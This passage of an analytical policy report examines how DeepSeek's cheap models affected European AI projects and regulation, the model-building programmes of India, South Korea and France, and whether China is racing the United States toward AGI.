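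| Servers of DeepSeek and High-Flyer, as SemiAnalysis estimated | $1.6 billion | 290 | About 50,000 chips |
| EU gigafactory fund | $21 billion | 3,700 | Four sites with about 400,000 chips |

DeepSeek's figure for V3's training run leaves out most of what a research project pays for, so comparing it with OpenEuroLLM's budget doesn't show that Europe had enough money for a DeepSeek and wasted it. The comparison shows only that the project could have afforded to rent the chips for one successful run if it had already known how to carry out that run. Spread over 20 organisations and three years, OpenEuroLLM's budget comes to about €620,000 each per year, enough for a small team.

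The comparison with DeepSeek's hardware is better evidence of the difference in resources, although it exaggerates the difference because OpenEuroLLM trains its models on public supercomputers that governments pay for separately. DeepSeek could decide for itself how to use its chips, whereas European researchers had to apply for time on shared machines.

A year later, in March 2026, OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* reported that the project had secured substantial time on four supercomputers but would still need more. Hajič called this need a significant challenge for building the final models.

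By then the project had released small reference models in various languages, each with 2 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. Other researchers can use them as a baseline for comparing languages and tests. The project had also trained models of the same size on 4 trillion tokens to find the best mixture of languages. The number of tokens a developer can process is limited, so adding Finnish text leaves less room for other text, and testing mixtures on small models first takes much less computation. Training one of the 4-trillion-token models took about 4.8 × 10²² operations, by the rule of thumb applied to V3 earlier, and V3 took nearly 70 times as many.

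The project's most useful results so far may be its data. It helped create MixtureVitae, a collection of training text whose licences allow reuse. The project says this was the first such collection to match strong ones that lack such licences, and that it worked especially well for mathematics and code. The project also generated artificial text for languages with little real text. These are sensible achievements for a public research project, but they did not rival R1. The project planned to release a model with 8 billion parameters next, followed by a larger one.

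Its partner in producing the artificial text was EuroLLM, a separate project despite the similar name. EuroLLM used Europe's public supercomputers to build a 22-billion-parameter model, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty*. That model is much larger than anything OpenEuroLLM had released by March 2026, but far smaller than V3.

### What a "European DeepSeek" would be

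A "European DeepSeek" could mean a model that is cheap, open or independent, and the episode gave Europeans hope for all three. Lawrence and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, were mainly interested in cost. Kaffee said that efficient, high-quality models were no longer limited to technology giants with huge amounts of hardware.

Gabriele Columbro, head of the Linux Foundation's European branch, which supports open-source software, cared more about openness. In *Open Source AI*, Columbro (2025) rejected the "Sputnik moment" interpretation because he thought DeepSeek's success was about what people can build when they share their work, rather than rivalry between China and the United States. He also compared V3's cost of $5.6 million with a reported $78 million for GPT-4o, but this supports his argument less well because a model can be cheap without being open.

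European governments increasingly valued independence in AI. OpenEuroLLM and EUROPA both aim to give Europe its own models, which German politicians wanted partly for reasons that had little to do with China. In July 2026 Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, called for faster progress towards self-sufficiency after a security breach during an OpenAI test, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *German Minister Urges Faster AI Self-Sufficiency After OpenAI Test Breach* (2026).

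These aims can conflict. A European company that wants a cheap and open model can download DeepSeek's and adapt it. Nobody could take that model away, but the company would still depend on a Chinese firm for the next one. Training a new model in Europe would avoid this but cost much more. But the supercomputers that OpenEuroLLM uses contain American-designed chips, so a model trained on them would still depend partly on American technology, as DeepSeek's own models do.

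### Whether DeepSeek helped to loosen the AI rules

A law that took effect in July 2026 simplified the EU's AI rules, mainly by postponing duties for systems the AI Act treats as high-risk. In Washington, Sacks had used DeepSeek to defend the repeal of Biden's order. In its main statements in early 2025, the Commission gave other reasons for simplification, though it could easily have made a similar argument.

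On 29 January, von der Leyen said that European businesses had complained about complexity and slow permits. She promised to cut reporting requirements by 25 per cent for all companies and by 35 per cent for smaller ones. Her first proposals concerned environmental and financial reporting, with other sectors to follow. In Paris she defended the AI Act as a single set of safety rules in place of 27 national ones, then promised to "cut red tape". She did not mention DeepSeek on either occasion. Members of the European Parliament may have cited DeepSeek during the later negotiations, but the campaign for simpler rules came from Draghi's report and from business complaints that predated R1.

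DeepSeek's success was weak evidence that the AI Act had held European companies back. The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Training V3 took about a third of that, so a European company could have built the same model without reaching the threshold, and publishing the weights would have exempted it from some of the remaining duties. None of these duties applied when R1 was released in January 2025, because they began only that August, although companies may have worried about them in advance.

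By June 2026, Virkkunen wanted Europe to move faster on AI without weakening its core rules. It is debatable whether the July law did that, since postponing a rule weakens it during the delay.

### Restrictions on the app

European regulators were less welcoming to DeepSeek's app than politicians were to its methods. On 30 January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority ordered the companies behind DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The companies had told the authority, in response to its questions, that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The newsletter European Deeptech reported in *DeupSeuk, a glossy new EU Competition Compass* that Irish and British officials had also begun making inquiries. The Italian authority had blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, so its action against DeepSeek was not simply hostility to a Chinese company.

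The main legal problem was where users' data went. DeepSeek's app collected conversations, IP addresses and typing rhythms, and could store them in China, where the security services might obtain them. The EU's data-protection law allows companies to send personal data abroad only if it will be comparably protected there, and the EU has not recognised China as providing such protection. Dieter Kugelmann, a German data-protection commissioner, said DeepSeek seemed to be lacking "in pretty much everything" the law required. In June 2025 Berlin's commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful content, leaving them to decide whether to remove it from their stores.

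Governments added security restrictions, as American agencies had done. In July 2025, for example, the Czech government barred its public administration from using DeepSeek's products.

Europeans could still run DeepSeek's published models on their own servers, which avoids the data-protection problem. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, also worried that a Chinese model could influence how people search for information and think. Running the model in Europe does not remove that danger, because developers can train censorship into the weights.

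## Whether DeepSeek put frontier AI within reach of middle powers

On 30 January 2025, three days after the market fell, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced plans for an Indian model that would compete with ChatGPT and R1. He answered doubts about the size of the government's investment in AI by pointing to DeepSeek: "$5.5 million and a very very powerful model", as Brij (2025) quoted him. India is a middle power, a state with substantial resources but far less AI capacity than the United States or China. If a few million dollars really bought a model near the frontier, dozens of governments could afford one, and an agreement to limit frontier AI would need many more signatures.

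### India's programme

Vaishnaw offered Indian developers access to 18,693 chips. Private suppliers, including Jio Platforms and Tata Communications, would rent them out, and the government would pay 40 per cent of the cost. Daily Excelsior's *Global AI race* reported his forecast that at least six developers could build a "world class" foundation model, a large general model that others adapt for particular uses. He thought they would need 10 months at most, and perhaps only four.

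Much of this predated R1. The government told the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2025) that the cabinet had approved the IndiaAI Mission, including a pool of at least 10,000 chips, on 7 March 2024. The suppliers could hardly have bid for and won their contracts in the three days after the market fell.

The invitation to build Indian models came ten days after R1's release and drew 67 proposals, according to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*. But the money came from the mission's existing budget of about $1.2 billion, and the government had already backed a language model project, BharatGen, in 2024. DeepSeek gave the programme a new justification and may have sped up the invitation.

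Officials also began comparing India's chips with DeepSeek's. PIB's *India's AI Revolution* (2025), a government briefing from March, put the Indian pool at "nearly nine times" DeepSeek's capacity. That figure compares chips for the whole country with the 2,048 that DeepSeek used for one training run. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent fund had about 50,000, which would make India's pool a little over a third as large. NITI Aayog (2025), the government's policy think tank, was more careful. It compared DeepSeek's effect on the industry to Sputnik's, but qualified the low cost with the words "if these claims hold true".

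India's shared pool had passed 34,000 chips by the end of May 2025, when PIB's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) announced three more start-ups that would build models. By February 2026 the government had received more than 500 proposals and chosen 12 firms, according to PIB.

Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up, won the largest subsidy, 987 million rupees (about $11.5 million) towards six months' use of 4,096 Nvidia H100s. Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs* reports that the state would receive equity in return. Sarvam agreed to publish its models after a technology entrepreneur asked why taxpayer-subsidised work should stay closed.

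Sarvam presented two models at a summit in February 2026, one with about 30 billion parameters and one with about 105 billion. The larger model came two or three months later than Vaishnaw's most cautious forecast. BharatGen presented a 17-billion-parameter model at the same summit, as ETV Bharat's *Sarvam AI And BharatGen Unveil Their Latest AI Models* (2026) reported. Gnani, another of the 12 firms, had built a speech system. IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products*, an Indian research institute's review, put delivery at 15 per cent of the programme's target.

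### South Korea's chips and its national competition

South Korea's science minister, Yoo Sang-im, said on 4 February 2025 that DeepSeek had given "considerable courage" to Korean start-ups. He thought that about ten Korean models could become like DeepSeek, though he admitted they were more than 10 per cent less accurate. The ministry had planned to acquire 30,000 chips by 2030, but he now wanted them by early 2027 at the latest, a change he described in Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Sang-im "Securing 15,000 GPUs Within This Year"* as "just bringing it forward".

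The same day, the opposition Democratic Party held an emergency meeting on the "DeepSeek Shock". Industry and politicians were calling for a supplementary budget of up to 5 trillion won, about $3.8 billion, according to Asia Business Daily's *Up to 5 Trillion Won Sought*. Two weeks later the acting president, Choi Sang-mok, set a target of 10,000 chips for 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that South Korea had owned only about 2,000 H100s at the end of 2023.

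DeepSeek's influence is easier to see in South Korea than in India. The government already had a computing plan due in the first quarter of 2025, and Asia Business Daily's *Choi Acting President* reports that it broadened the plan in response to DeepSeek. But Choi also cited enormous American and European investment plans, so DeepSeek was not the only pressure. By July 2025 the government had announced it would spend about 1.46 trillion won on 13,000 chips, according to the OECD's *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026).

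The government also set up a competition to build a national foundation model. Five teams started in late 2025, and four remained by the following summer. On 18 August 2026 the science ministry eliminated Motif Technologies and kept the teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*, noted that Motif had done very well on international benchmarks. Its model had the highest score of the four on Artificial Analysis's general index.

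Motif could lose because that index supplied only 25 of the 100 points. According to Seoul Shinmun's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SKT·업스테이지 3파전 압축… 모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026), another 15 points came from a Korean benchmark, 35 from experts who assessed how the models would benefit industry, and 25 from users. The ministry evidently accepted a lower score on the index to get a model that Korean companies and the public would adopt. It plans to choose two finalists in early 2027.

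### The argument in four steps

Vaishnaw's remark implies an argument that many people made in early 2025:

1. DeepSeek built a near-frontier model for a few million dollars.
2. It published its methods.
3. A middle power can afford a few million dollars.
4. Therefore a middle power can build a near-frontier model.

The third step is true, because India's AI mission had a budget more than 200 times what DeepSeek reported spending on V3's training run. The other premises are only partly true, and the conclusion also depends on the frontier not advancing while the newcomer builds.

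DeepSeek's figure covered only the price of a successful training run, so the first premise leaves out the cost of learning how to carry one out. A newcomer needs more experiments than an experienced team and may lose a full run to a bad setting or a hardware fault. If each full run succeeds with probability s, the team should expect to pay for an average of 1/s runs to get one success. At s = 0.5, the expected cost of full runs is twice the headline price.

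Sarvam's subsidized chips allow a rough comparison with DeepSeek. If the company kept all 4,096 running for six months, it used about 18 million chip-hours, more than six times what V3's official run took. Its H100s are also slightly better for this work than DeepSeek's H800s. Yet Sarvam's best model has about 10 billion active parameters, compared with V3's 37 billion. Some of the hours presumably went to the smaller model and to experiments, and some chips may have stood idle. DeepSeek had similar expenses but left them out of its $5.6 million figure.

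The South Korean government has budgeted as though building a frontier model costs far more than DeepSeek V3's headline figure. In the second half of 2026, it planned to give each remaining team about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, at a cost of 40 billion won (roughly $30 million) per team. That is more than five times V3's figure, and it doesn't include the cost of researchers.

Skilled people may be harder to find than money. Yoo said that South Korea produced only 2 per cent of the AI researchers in the world's top fifth, according to Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Sang-im "Korean AI Technology One Year Behind Europe... Radical Support Needed"*. Daum's *Experts call on Korea to form 'DeepSeek-pursuing' task force* covered a ministry seminar on R1 at which one professor proposed a special team with unprecedented support and freedom from regulation. High-Flyer had spent years building large computing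 clusters before DeepSeek existed, and a ministry cannot gain that experience by buying chips.

The second premise is better supported. Sarvam AI described using an "expert-bias term" to spread work evenly among the experts in its models, which is essentially the method DeepSeek published with V3. But DeepSeek published its methods without its training data. Sarvam found that most public collections of training questions were repetitive and too easy, so it had to select questions carefully and generate more of its own. The published methods lower a newcomer's costs, but they don't close the gap with richer companies, which can use them too.

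A newcomer can get by with less data and fewer experiments by distilling a stronger model. A government that wanted to respect American companies' terms of use would probably distil open Chinese models. Developers can also distil their own models. For Solar Open 2, Upstage's entry in the Korean competition, developers trained 12 specialised models and then transferred their skills into one, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). That method needs no outside model to learn from, but the developers have to train the specialists themselves first.

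### A frontier that moves

A government that takes 13 months to match today's best model will be 13 months behind when it finishes. To finish level with the leaders, it has to aim for a model that nobody has built yet, which it cannot learn to make from public methods or other companies' outputs.

This is close to what happened in India. Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026) compared models on the Artificial Analysis index on 20 August 2026. Sarvam's larger model scored 11.9 out of 100, at least as high as any model released before OpenAI's o1-preview on 12 September 2024. But by the time of the comparison, the best American model scored 63.1, and 171 of the 257 models on sale scored higher than Sarvam's.

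So Vaishnaw was less wrong about the price than the ranking suggests. India got a model probably somewhat weaker than R1 for a subsidy about twice DeepSeek's headline figure. The model was about 17 months behind the frontier at launch and nearly two years behind by August.

South Korea and France came much closer. Artificial Analysis changes its tests every few months, so scores are comparable only within one version of its index. The table uses two versions. The South Korean scores come from Edaily and the French ones from Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*.

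| Model | Country | Index v4.1.1, August 2026 | Index v5, from late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | United States | 63 | – |
| Kimi K3 | China | 60 | – |
| Motif 3 | South Korea | 47 | – |
| Solar Open 2 | South Korea | 37 | – |
| A.X K2 | South Korea | 35 | – |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | South Korea | 31 | – |
| Sarvam 105B | India | 12 (estimate) | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | – | 58 |
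| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | – | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | – | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | – | 26 |

Mistral Large 4 is the strongest evidence that a company outside the two leading countries can compete. Mistral launched the model, which has about a trillion parameters, in October 2026. Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4* reported that Mistral had trained it on only 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. At launch, a preview scored 38 on the then-current version of the index, compared with 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis called Mistral's model the most intelligent from outside the United States and China.

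At least five open Chinese models still scored higher than Mistral Large 4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Independent tests rank Mistral’s new trillion-parameter Large 4 the best AI model*. One of them, GLM-5.3-Flash, was less than a third of the Mistral model's size and cost about a fifth as much per task at list price. On the index that Artificial Analysis rebuilt at the end of October, the finished Mistral model scored less than half as much as the leader.

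Motif 3's score of 47 in August and Mistral's 38 in October aren't directly comparable, because the October version of the test was harder. Kimi K3's score fell from 60 to 44 between the two versions. If Artificial Analysis also ran Motif 3 on the October version, its verdict on Mistral implies that Motif 3 scored no more than 38.

The same problem affects a claim by the Korean science ministry. OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로* reports that the gap between the best Korean model and the world leader shrank from 19 points to 16 between the competition's first two evaluations. But Sarvam's larger model scored 18 in April, in Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), and 12 in August, with no change to the model that would explain the drop. Although the August figure was an estimate, a drop that large suggests that the scale had changed. South Korea may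 well be keeping pace with the leaders, but a three-point gain is too small to show that it is catching up.

### Four different goals

Whether DeepSeek brought AI within reach depends on what a government wants to do with it.

Running an open model is the easiest goal. If each parameter takes one byte of memory, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters fill 2.8 terabytes, about the capacity of 20 Nvidia H200s. To leave room for working memory, a ministry might use 32 chips, which would cost about $1 million at SemiAnalysis's estimated average price. It would need many more to serve a whole country, but it could buy them as demand grew. The model would be well behind the best closed ones. On 29 October, ITHome reported that no model with published weights had scored above 32 on the new index, compared with 58 for the leader. Moonshot had promised to publish the weights of K3.1 Pro, which scored 46,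 by 4 November.

Adapting an open model costs more, but still very little compared with building one. Before Sarvam trained its own model, it adapted a small Mistral model to make Sarvam M. Adaptation works best for needs that the original developers neglected. None of the nine tests in the August index covered an Indian language, so a model with a poor score might still be the best one for reading a land record in Marathi. A government that mainly wants such services has little reason to care about its place on the index.

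South Korea and Mistral have tried to train competitive models from scratch, with some success. LG's researchers concluded that this could not be done cheaply. Lim Woo-hyung, a co-head of LG AI Research, said that small models alone would not close the gap with the largest technology companies and that scaling up was unavoidable (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*). SK Telecom had reached the same conclusion, since its latest model had 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion in the previous one.

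No middle power's model in these comparisons came close to first place overall, and neither did any Chinese model on the newest index. DeepSeek did not lead in January 2025 either, so its success was evidence only that a skilled follower could get close to the frontier.

### A budget for a hypothetical state

Suppose a middle power with no large AI company wants to train one competitive model. Its costs are:

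total = p × h × (n + m) + staff + data

Here h is the number of chip-hours in one full training run, p is the price of a chip-hour, n is the number of full runs including failures, and m is the computing used for smaller experiments, measured in full runs.

The low estimate uses DeepSeek's figures for V3. In the high estimate, the state trains for three months on 3,800 chips, the number Mistral used, and pays what South Korea pays for B200s, about $7 per chip-hour at the exchange rate in the OECD's entry. The remaining figures are assumptions, chosen to show how much the answer depends on them.

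| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours in one full run (h) | 2.8 million | 8.3 million |
| Price per chip-hour (p) | $2 | $7 |
| Full runs (n) | 1 | 2 |
| Experiments, in full runs (m) | 1 | 5 |
| **Computing** | **$11 million** | **$410 million** |
| Staff | $5 million (50 people for 1 year at $100,000) | $300 million (300 people for 2 years at $500,000) |
| Data, storage and testing | $2 million | $50 million |
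| **Total** | **$18 million** | **$760 million** |

The estimates differ by a factor of about 42, but the longer training run and more expensive chips raise the cost of a single run by a factor of only about 10. The remaining difference comes mostly from the cost of experiments, failures and researchers.

Buying the chips would not save much. At about $85,000 each, the average price South Korea paid, 3,800 of them would cost roughly $320 million before electricity. The programme in the high estimate would use them for 21 of 24 months, and by then they would no longer be the latest model.

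India's mission had about $250 million a year, which also had to cover projects unrelated to language models. The whole budget would pay for almost 14 models a year at the low estimate, or one every three years at the high one. Results from 2026 suggest that the low estimate is realistic for a model like Sarvam's, which is roughly two years behind the frontier. A state that wants to get as close to the frontier as Mistral would probably have to pay closer to the high estimate, unless it already has experienced researchers or companies willing to share the cost.

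One model is also not enough, because it soon falls behind. If the cost C of a model at the same distance from the frontier grows by a factor g each year, even after improvements in efficiency, then a new model every year for n years costs:

C × (gⁿ − 1) / (g − 1)

If the cost doubles every year, five models, built one a year, together cost 31 times as much as the first. The low estimate then becomes about $560 million, less than half of the Indian mission's budget, and the high estimate becomes about $24 billion, nearly 19 times that budget. Nobody knows whether costs will keep rising that fast, but the growth rate matters far more to a finance ministry than whether V3 cost $6 million or $11 million.

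### What a middle power would give up

Most middle powers would lose little technology by agreeing not to build frontier models, as long as they could still run open models, adapt them and train weaker ones. India would give up almost nothing it now has or could soon expect to have. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the Indian software company Infosys, argued in August 2026 that India should stop chasing the frontier anyway, because models would become a commodity and the profits would go to those who found uses for them. Infosys sells software services, so it would benefit if he were right, but India's heavy use of foreign models supports his argument. In the first seven months of 2026, 94 per cent of India's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, went to American and Chinese models.

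South Korea would give up more. Its best model is closer to the frontier, and its companies intend to keep scaling up. The government also values rank for its own sake. Choi wanted the country to become one of the "top three AI powers", and in August 2026 the ministry claimed that South Korea already ranked third. The country could hold that rank without ever leading, but it would lose its claim to it if it agreed to stop competing.

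Governments also want a national model in case they lose access to foreign ones. Ryu Je-myung, South Korea's vice science minister, argued in August 2026 that countries with the best models were starting to restrict their export, so Korea more urgently needed a strong model of its own for security and economic sovereignty. It is unclear how much a national model would add to the open models a country can already download.

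As an example with invented numbers, if a state had a 10 per cent chance each year of losing access to foreign models, and this would cost it $10 billion, its expected loss would be $1 billion a year. A national model that prevented half the damage would be worth $500 million a year. But if a downloaded model would already prevent 40 per cent of the damage, the national model would add only $100 million a year, much less than the high budget.

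This calculation assumes that other countries keep publishing good models. If an agreement also persuaded American and Chinese companies to stop releasing weights, downloaded models would gradually become outdated, and middle powers would lose much of their insurance just as they promised not to build their own models. They would have good reason to demand guaranteed access to foreign models in return for signing. For India, that guarantee could easily be worth more than the right to build a frontier model, but South Korea would still want compensation for its lost rank.

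Other countries might also want more from a middle power than a promise to stay behind the frontier. Mistral Large 4's best result was on a cybersecurity test, where it scored 82 per cent, ahead of every Chinese model in the comparison. GPT-6 Astra scored zero and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1 per cent, and both declined some of the tasks. Mistral planned to publish its model's weights by the end of October, after which neither the company nor the French government could stop anyone from using the model's cybersecurity ability. An agreement that covered only the most capable general models would not have applied to Mistral Large 4.

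## How China read the episode and whether it is racing

Liang Wenfeng met China's premier, Li Qiang, on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. According to the state news agency Xinhua, Li had invited experts and business people, including Liang, to comment on the government's draft annual report. Four weeks later, state television showed Liang at a meeting between President Xi Jinping and the heads of private companies. American alarm may have helped get him invited to the second meeting, but the first took place a week before the market fell.

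### What success brought DeepSeek

Private investors soon wanted to invest in Chinese AI. In March 2025, CNBC's *DeepSeek AI cranks open the spigots on Chinese venture capital* reported that the founder of one Chinese-backed company had compared the late rush of funds into his firm to an avalanche. Venture investment in China had fallen for three years, to $48.9 billion in 2024. State funds were interested in DeepSeek itself within weeks of R1's release, according to CNA's *DeepSeek's outside funding draws interest from Alibaba, Chinese state funds*, but the company took no outside money until June 2026.

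DeepSeek then raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) took the figures from a filing by a luggage maker that had invested indirectly. Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself, the internet company Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, contributed 1 billion, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026). At a $52 billion valuation, that would buy less than 0.3 per cent of the company. Early reports, such as The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round*, had suggested that the state would lead the round.

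The state fund did get better terms than anyone else. *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*, a Reuters story carried by Emirates 24/7, summarises a report by the technology news site The Information. According to that report, other investors had to invest through a partnership run by Liang, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. The state fund invested in DeepSeek directly, kept its votes and could sell sooner. Reuters could not verify the report. The fund's stake is too small to outvote Liang, but it gives the government a formal place inside the company.

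A second round that autumn was larger. Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026) reported in October that it might approach 100 billion yuan. BGR's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* put the state-owned share at 27 per cent of about $15 billion, or some $4 billion. It also credited the national AI fund with about $150 million, the value of the fund's 1 billion yuan investment in the first round, so the article may mix up the two rounds. If the 27 per cent is right, the state's financial interest in DeepSeek grew sharply within a few months.

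Success also brought Chinese AI companies closer official attention. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that Americans would press them for secrets or detain them as bargaining chips. The warning applied to leaders across the industry, so it is weak evidence about DeepSeek's own staff. China may have issued it to guard a technological lead, or because Canada had arrested a Huawei executive at Washington's request in 2018.

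### Claiming success while denying rivalry

In the summer of 2026, two state outlets published articles in English on what DeepSeek's success meant. The Global Times is a combative newspaper owned by the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main paper. The Global Times' *More 'DeepSeek moments' ahead* (2026) explained that the term "DeepSeek moment" borrows the logic of "Sputnik moment", and applied the term to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had come second on a coding leaderboard. It predicted more such moments, each narrowing the gap with the United States, and said that "nothing" could stop them.

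Two weeks later, People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) rejected the comparison as a relic of the Cold War. It attributed DeepSeek's openness to thousands of years of Chinese thought about harmony and shared benefit, and claimed that, unlike the military rivals of the Sputnik era, China develops advanced technology for all humanity, "not to outcompete rival powers". Yet its opening list of Chinese breakthroughs includes hypersonic systems, which are mainly used as weapons. Its account of DeepSeek is also strange because a hedge fund financed the company.

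The two articles can be reconciled, because a state can gain prestige without announcing that it is competing. China did not have to make the Sputnik comparison because Americans had already made it. Praise from a rival is also more convincing than praise from a country's own newspapers, and the Global Times relied on foreign sources throughout, quoting the former Google chief Eric Schmidt's admission that hardware controls had "failed to stop China".

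Denying rivalry also weakens the American case for export controls and makes Chinese models more attractive to countries that don't want to choose a side. If a later model disappoints, China is less likely to look as though it has lost a race. If China wants admiration for generosity, publishing a model's weights is itself the achievement, even though sharing usually makes an achievement less exclusive and so less impressive. Seeking admiration for generosity resembles the strategy Larson and Shevchenko describe, in which a lower-ranked state seeks recognition for something other than power. The Global Times wanted recognition for rank as well, which is why it printed the leaderboard position.

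Neither article is much evidence of whether China is racing. A government trying to reach the most advanced AI first would have good reason to deny it, and a government that wasn't trying would also deny it. Both articles were also written for foreigners. Plans addressed to Chinese officials are better evidence, and how the government uses its money and chips is better still.

### The argument that the race is a fiction

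Many Americans believe that China is racing them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, and then to superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk and governance, thinks this belief is largely mistaken. He argued in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* that China's strategy prioritizes long-term development.

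Ó hÉigeartaigh set out the case more fully in an essay called "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which Amadori and colleagues quote at length. In the strong version of the race story, AI speeds up AI research, and the leader turns its growing advantage into permanent dominance. Ó hÉigeartaigh objects that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He argues that the strong version comes almost entirely from the West, often from people who benefit from investment or lighter regulation, and that the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies. He still thinks AI might one day give its leader a lasting advantage, and he worries that a false story about a race could lead the US and China to start one.

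The story that China is racing to build AGI has well-documented American origins that predate DeepSeek, which gave believers a new argument. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI "Manhattan Project", after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and that OpenAI needed billions in public funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 Transformer article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, recounts the episode. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended that the United States start its own Manhattan Project for AGI, as *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out.

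People can benefit from saying that China is racing and still be right, so China's actions are better evidence. The most important document is AI Plus, a national plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, published in August 2025. It calls for AI throughout industry, science, consumer goods and public services. Its main targets are for adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A country could meet those targets with models well behind the frontier. Transformer reports that the plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population.

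China's latest Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but sets no deadline and names no preferred method. Chinese scientists also disagree about what the goal is. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, believes that true AGI would need a body to act in the physical world, in which case larger language models are the wrong route.

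Transformer's strongest point is that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power into one project. Amodei argued after R1 that nobody could easily hide millions of chips. If so, outsiders would probably notice a Chinese Manhattan Project, and their failure to find one is stronger evidence against it than official silence is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. It says only that China does not appear to be racing "at any rate in public".

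### Evidence that China is competing

DeepSeek fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument least well. In 2026 Liang told potential investors that he would put research ahead of quick profits, pursue AGI and keep publishing open models, according to Fortune (2026). The head of Alibaba has also called AGI his company's main objective. At least some Chinese companies are therefore pursuing the same goal as the American ones, and the government bought shares in DeepSeek knowing what Liang wanted.

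DeepSeek's two funding rounds in 2026 came to at least $19 billion, so its ambition to build AGI can no longer be dismissed for lack of money. Lack of money used to be a good reason to discount Chinese developers' ambitions. Transformer noted that Z.ai had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. American companies still spend far more on data centres.

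The Global Times claims, without giving a source, that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from about 10 per cent in 2021 to 41 per cent in 2026. DeepSeek has worked with Huawei on programming tools for Huawei's chips, which would make it easier to do without Nvidia. Becoming self-sufficient is expensive. A country racing to superintelligence would certainly do it, but so would one that only wanted AI in its factories and hospitals, if its main chip supplier were based in a rival country that kept changing its export rules.

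Chinese companies' repeated near-frontier releases, from R1 to Kimi K3, are similarly ambiguous. The Austrian international affairs institute oiip sees a consistent pattern of open models closing the gap within months. Following closely is a sensible way to win customers and costs less than leading. A Chinese model that moved clearly ahead would be harder to explain as a by-product of spreading AI through the economy.

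On the public evidence, Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that the Chinese government is not racing to build superintelligence. He is less persuasive if "the race" means competition for leadership in AI. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world by 2030, and Transformer traces American fears to that plan. Americans added the idea of a finishing line after which the loser could never recover, but they did not invent the rivalry. R1 showed that a Chinese company could build a model close to the frontier, and many Americans took this as proof of what the Chinese state intended. Air Force analysts made a similar mistake in 1960, when they inferred a huge missile force from what Soviet factories could produce.

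### Whether American reactions changed Chinese policy

The race story is self-fulfilling only if American reactions changed what China does. The questions asked above about Washington's measures, on timing, stated reasons and earlier plans, apply here too. The clearest signs would be an official deadline for AGI, a state project that pooled the country's chips, or an order to stop publishing model weights, especially if internal documents cited American plans as the reason.

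| Chinese step | Date | Did American conduct cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Li Qiang's meeting with Liang | January 2025 | No, it came before the alarm |
| Summons to Nvidia over suspected hidden functions in its chips | Summer 2025 | Partly, as a response to the dispute over chips |
| AI Plus | August 2025 | No sign of it, since the plan resembles the "Internet Plus" plan of 2015 |
| Five-Year Plan's line on general AI | March 2026 | Unclear, but party leaders had raised the subject in April 2023 |
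| State fund's investment in DeepSeek | June 2026 | Unclear, because R1's success was reason enough |
| Limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 | 2026 | Partly, though Washington had just relaxed its own limits |

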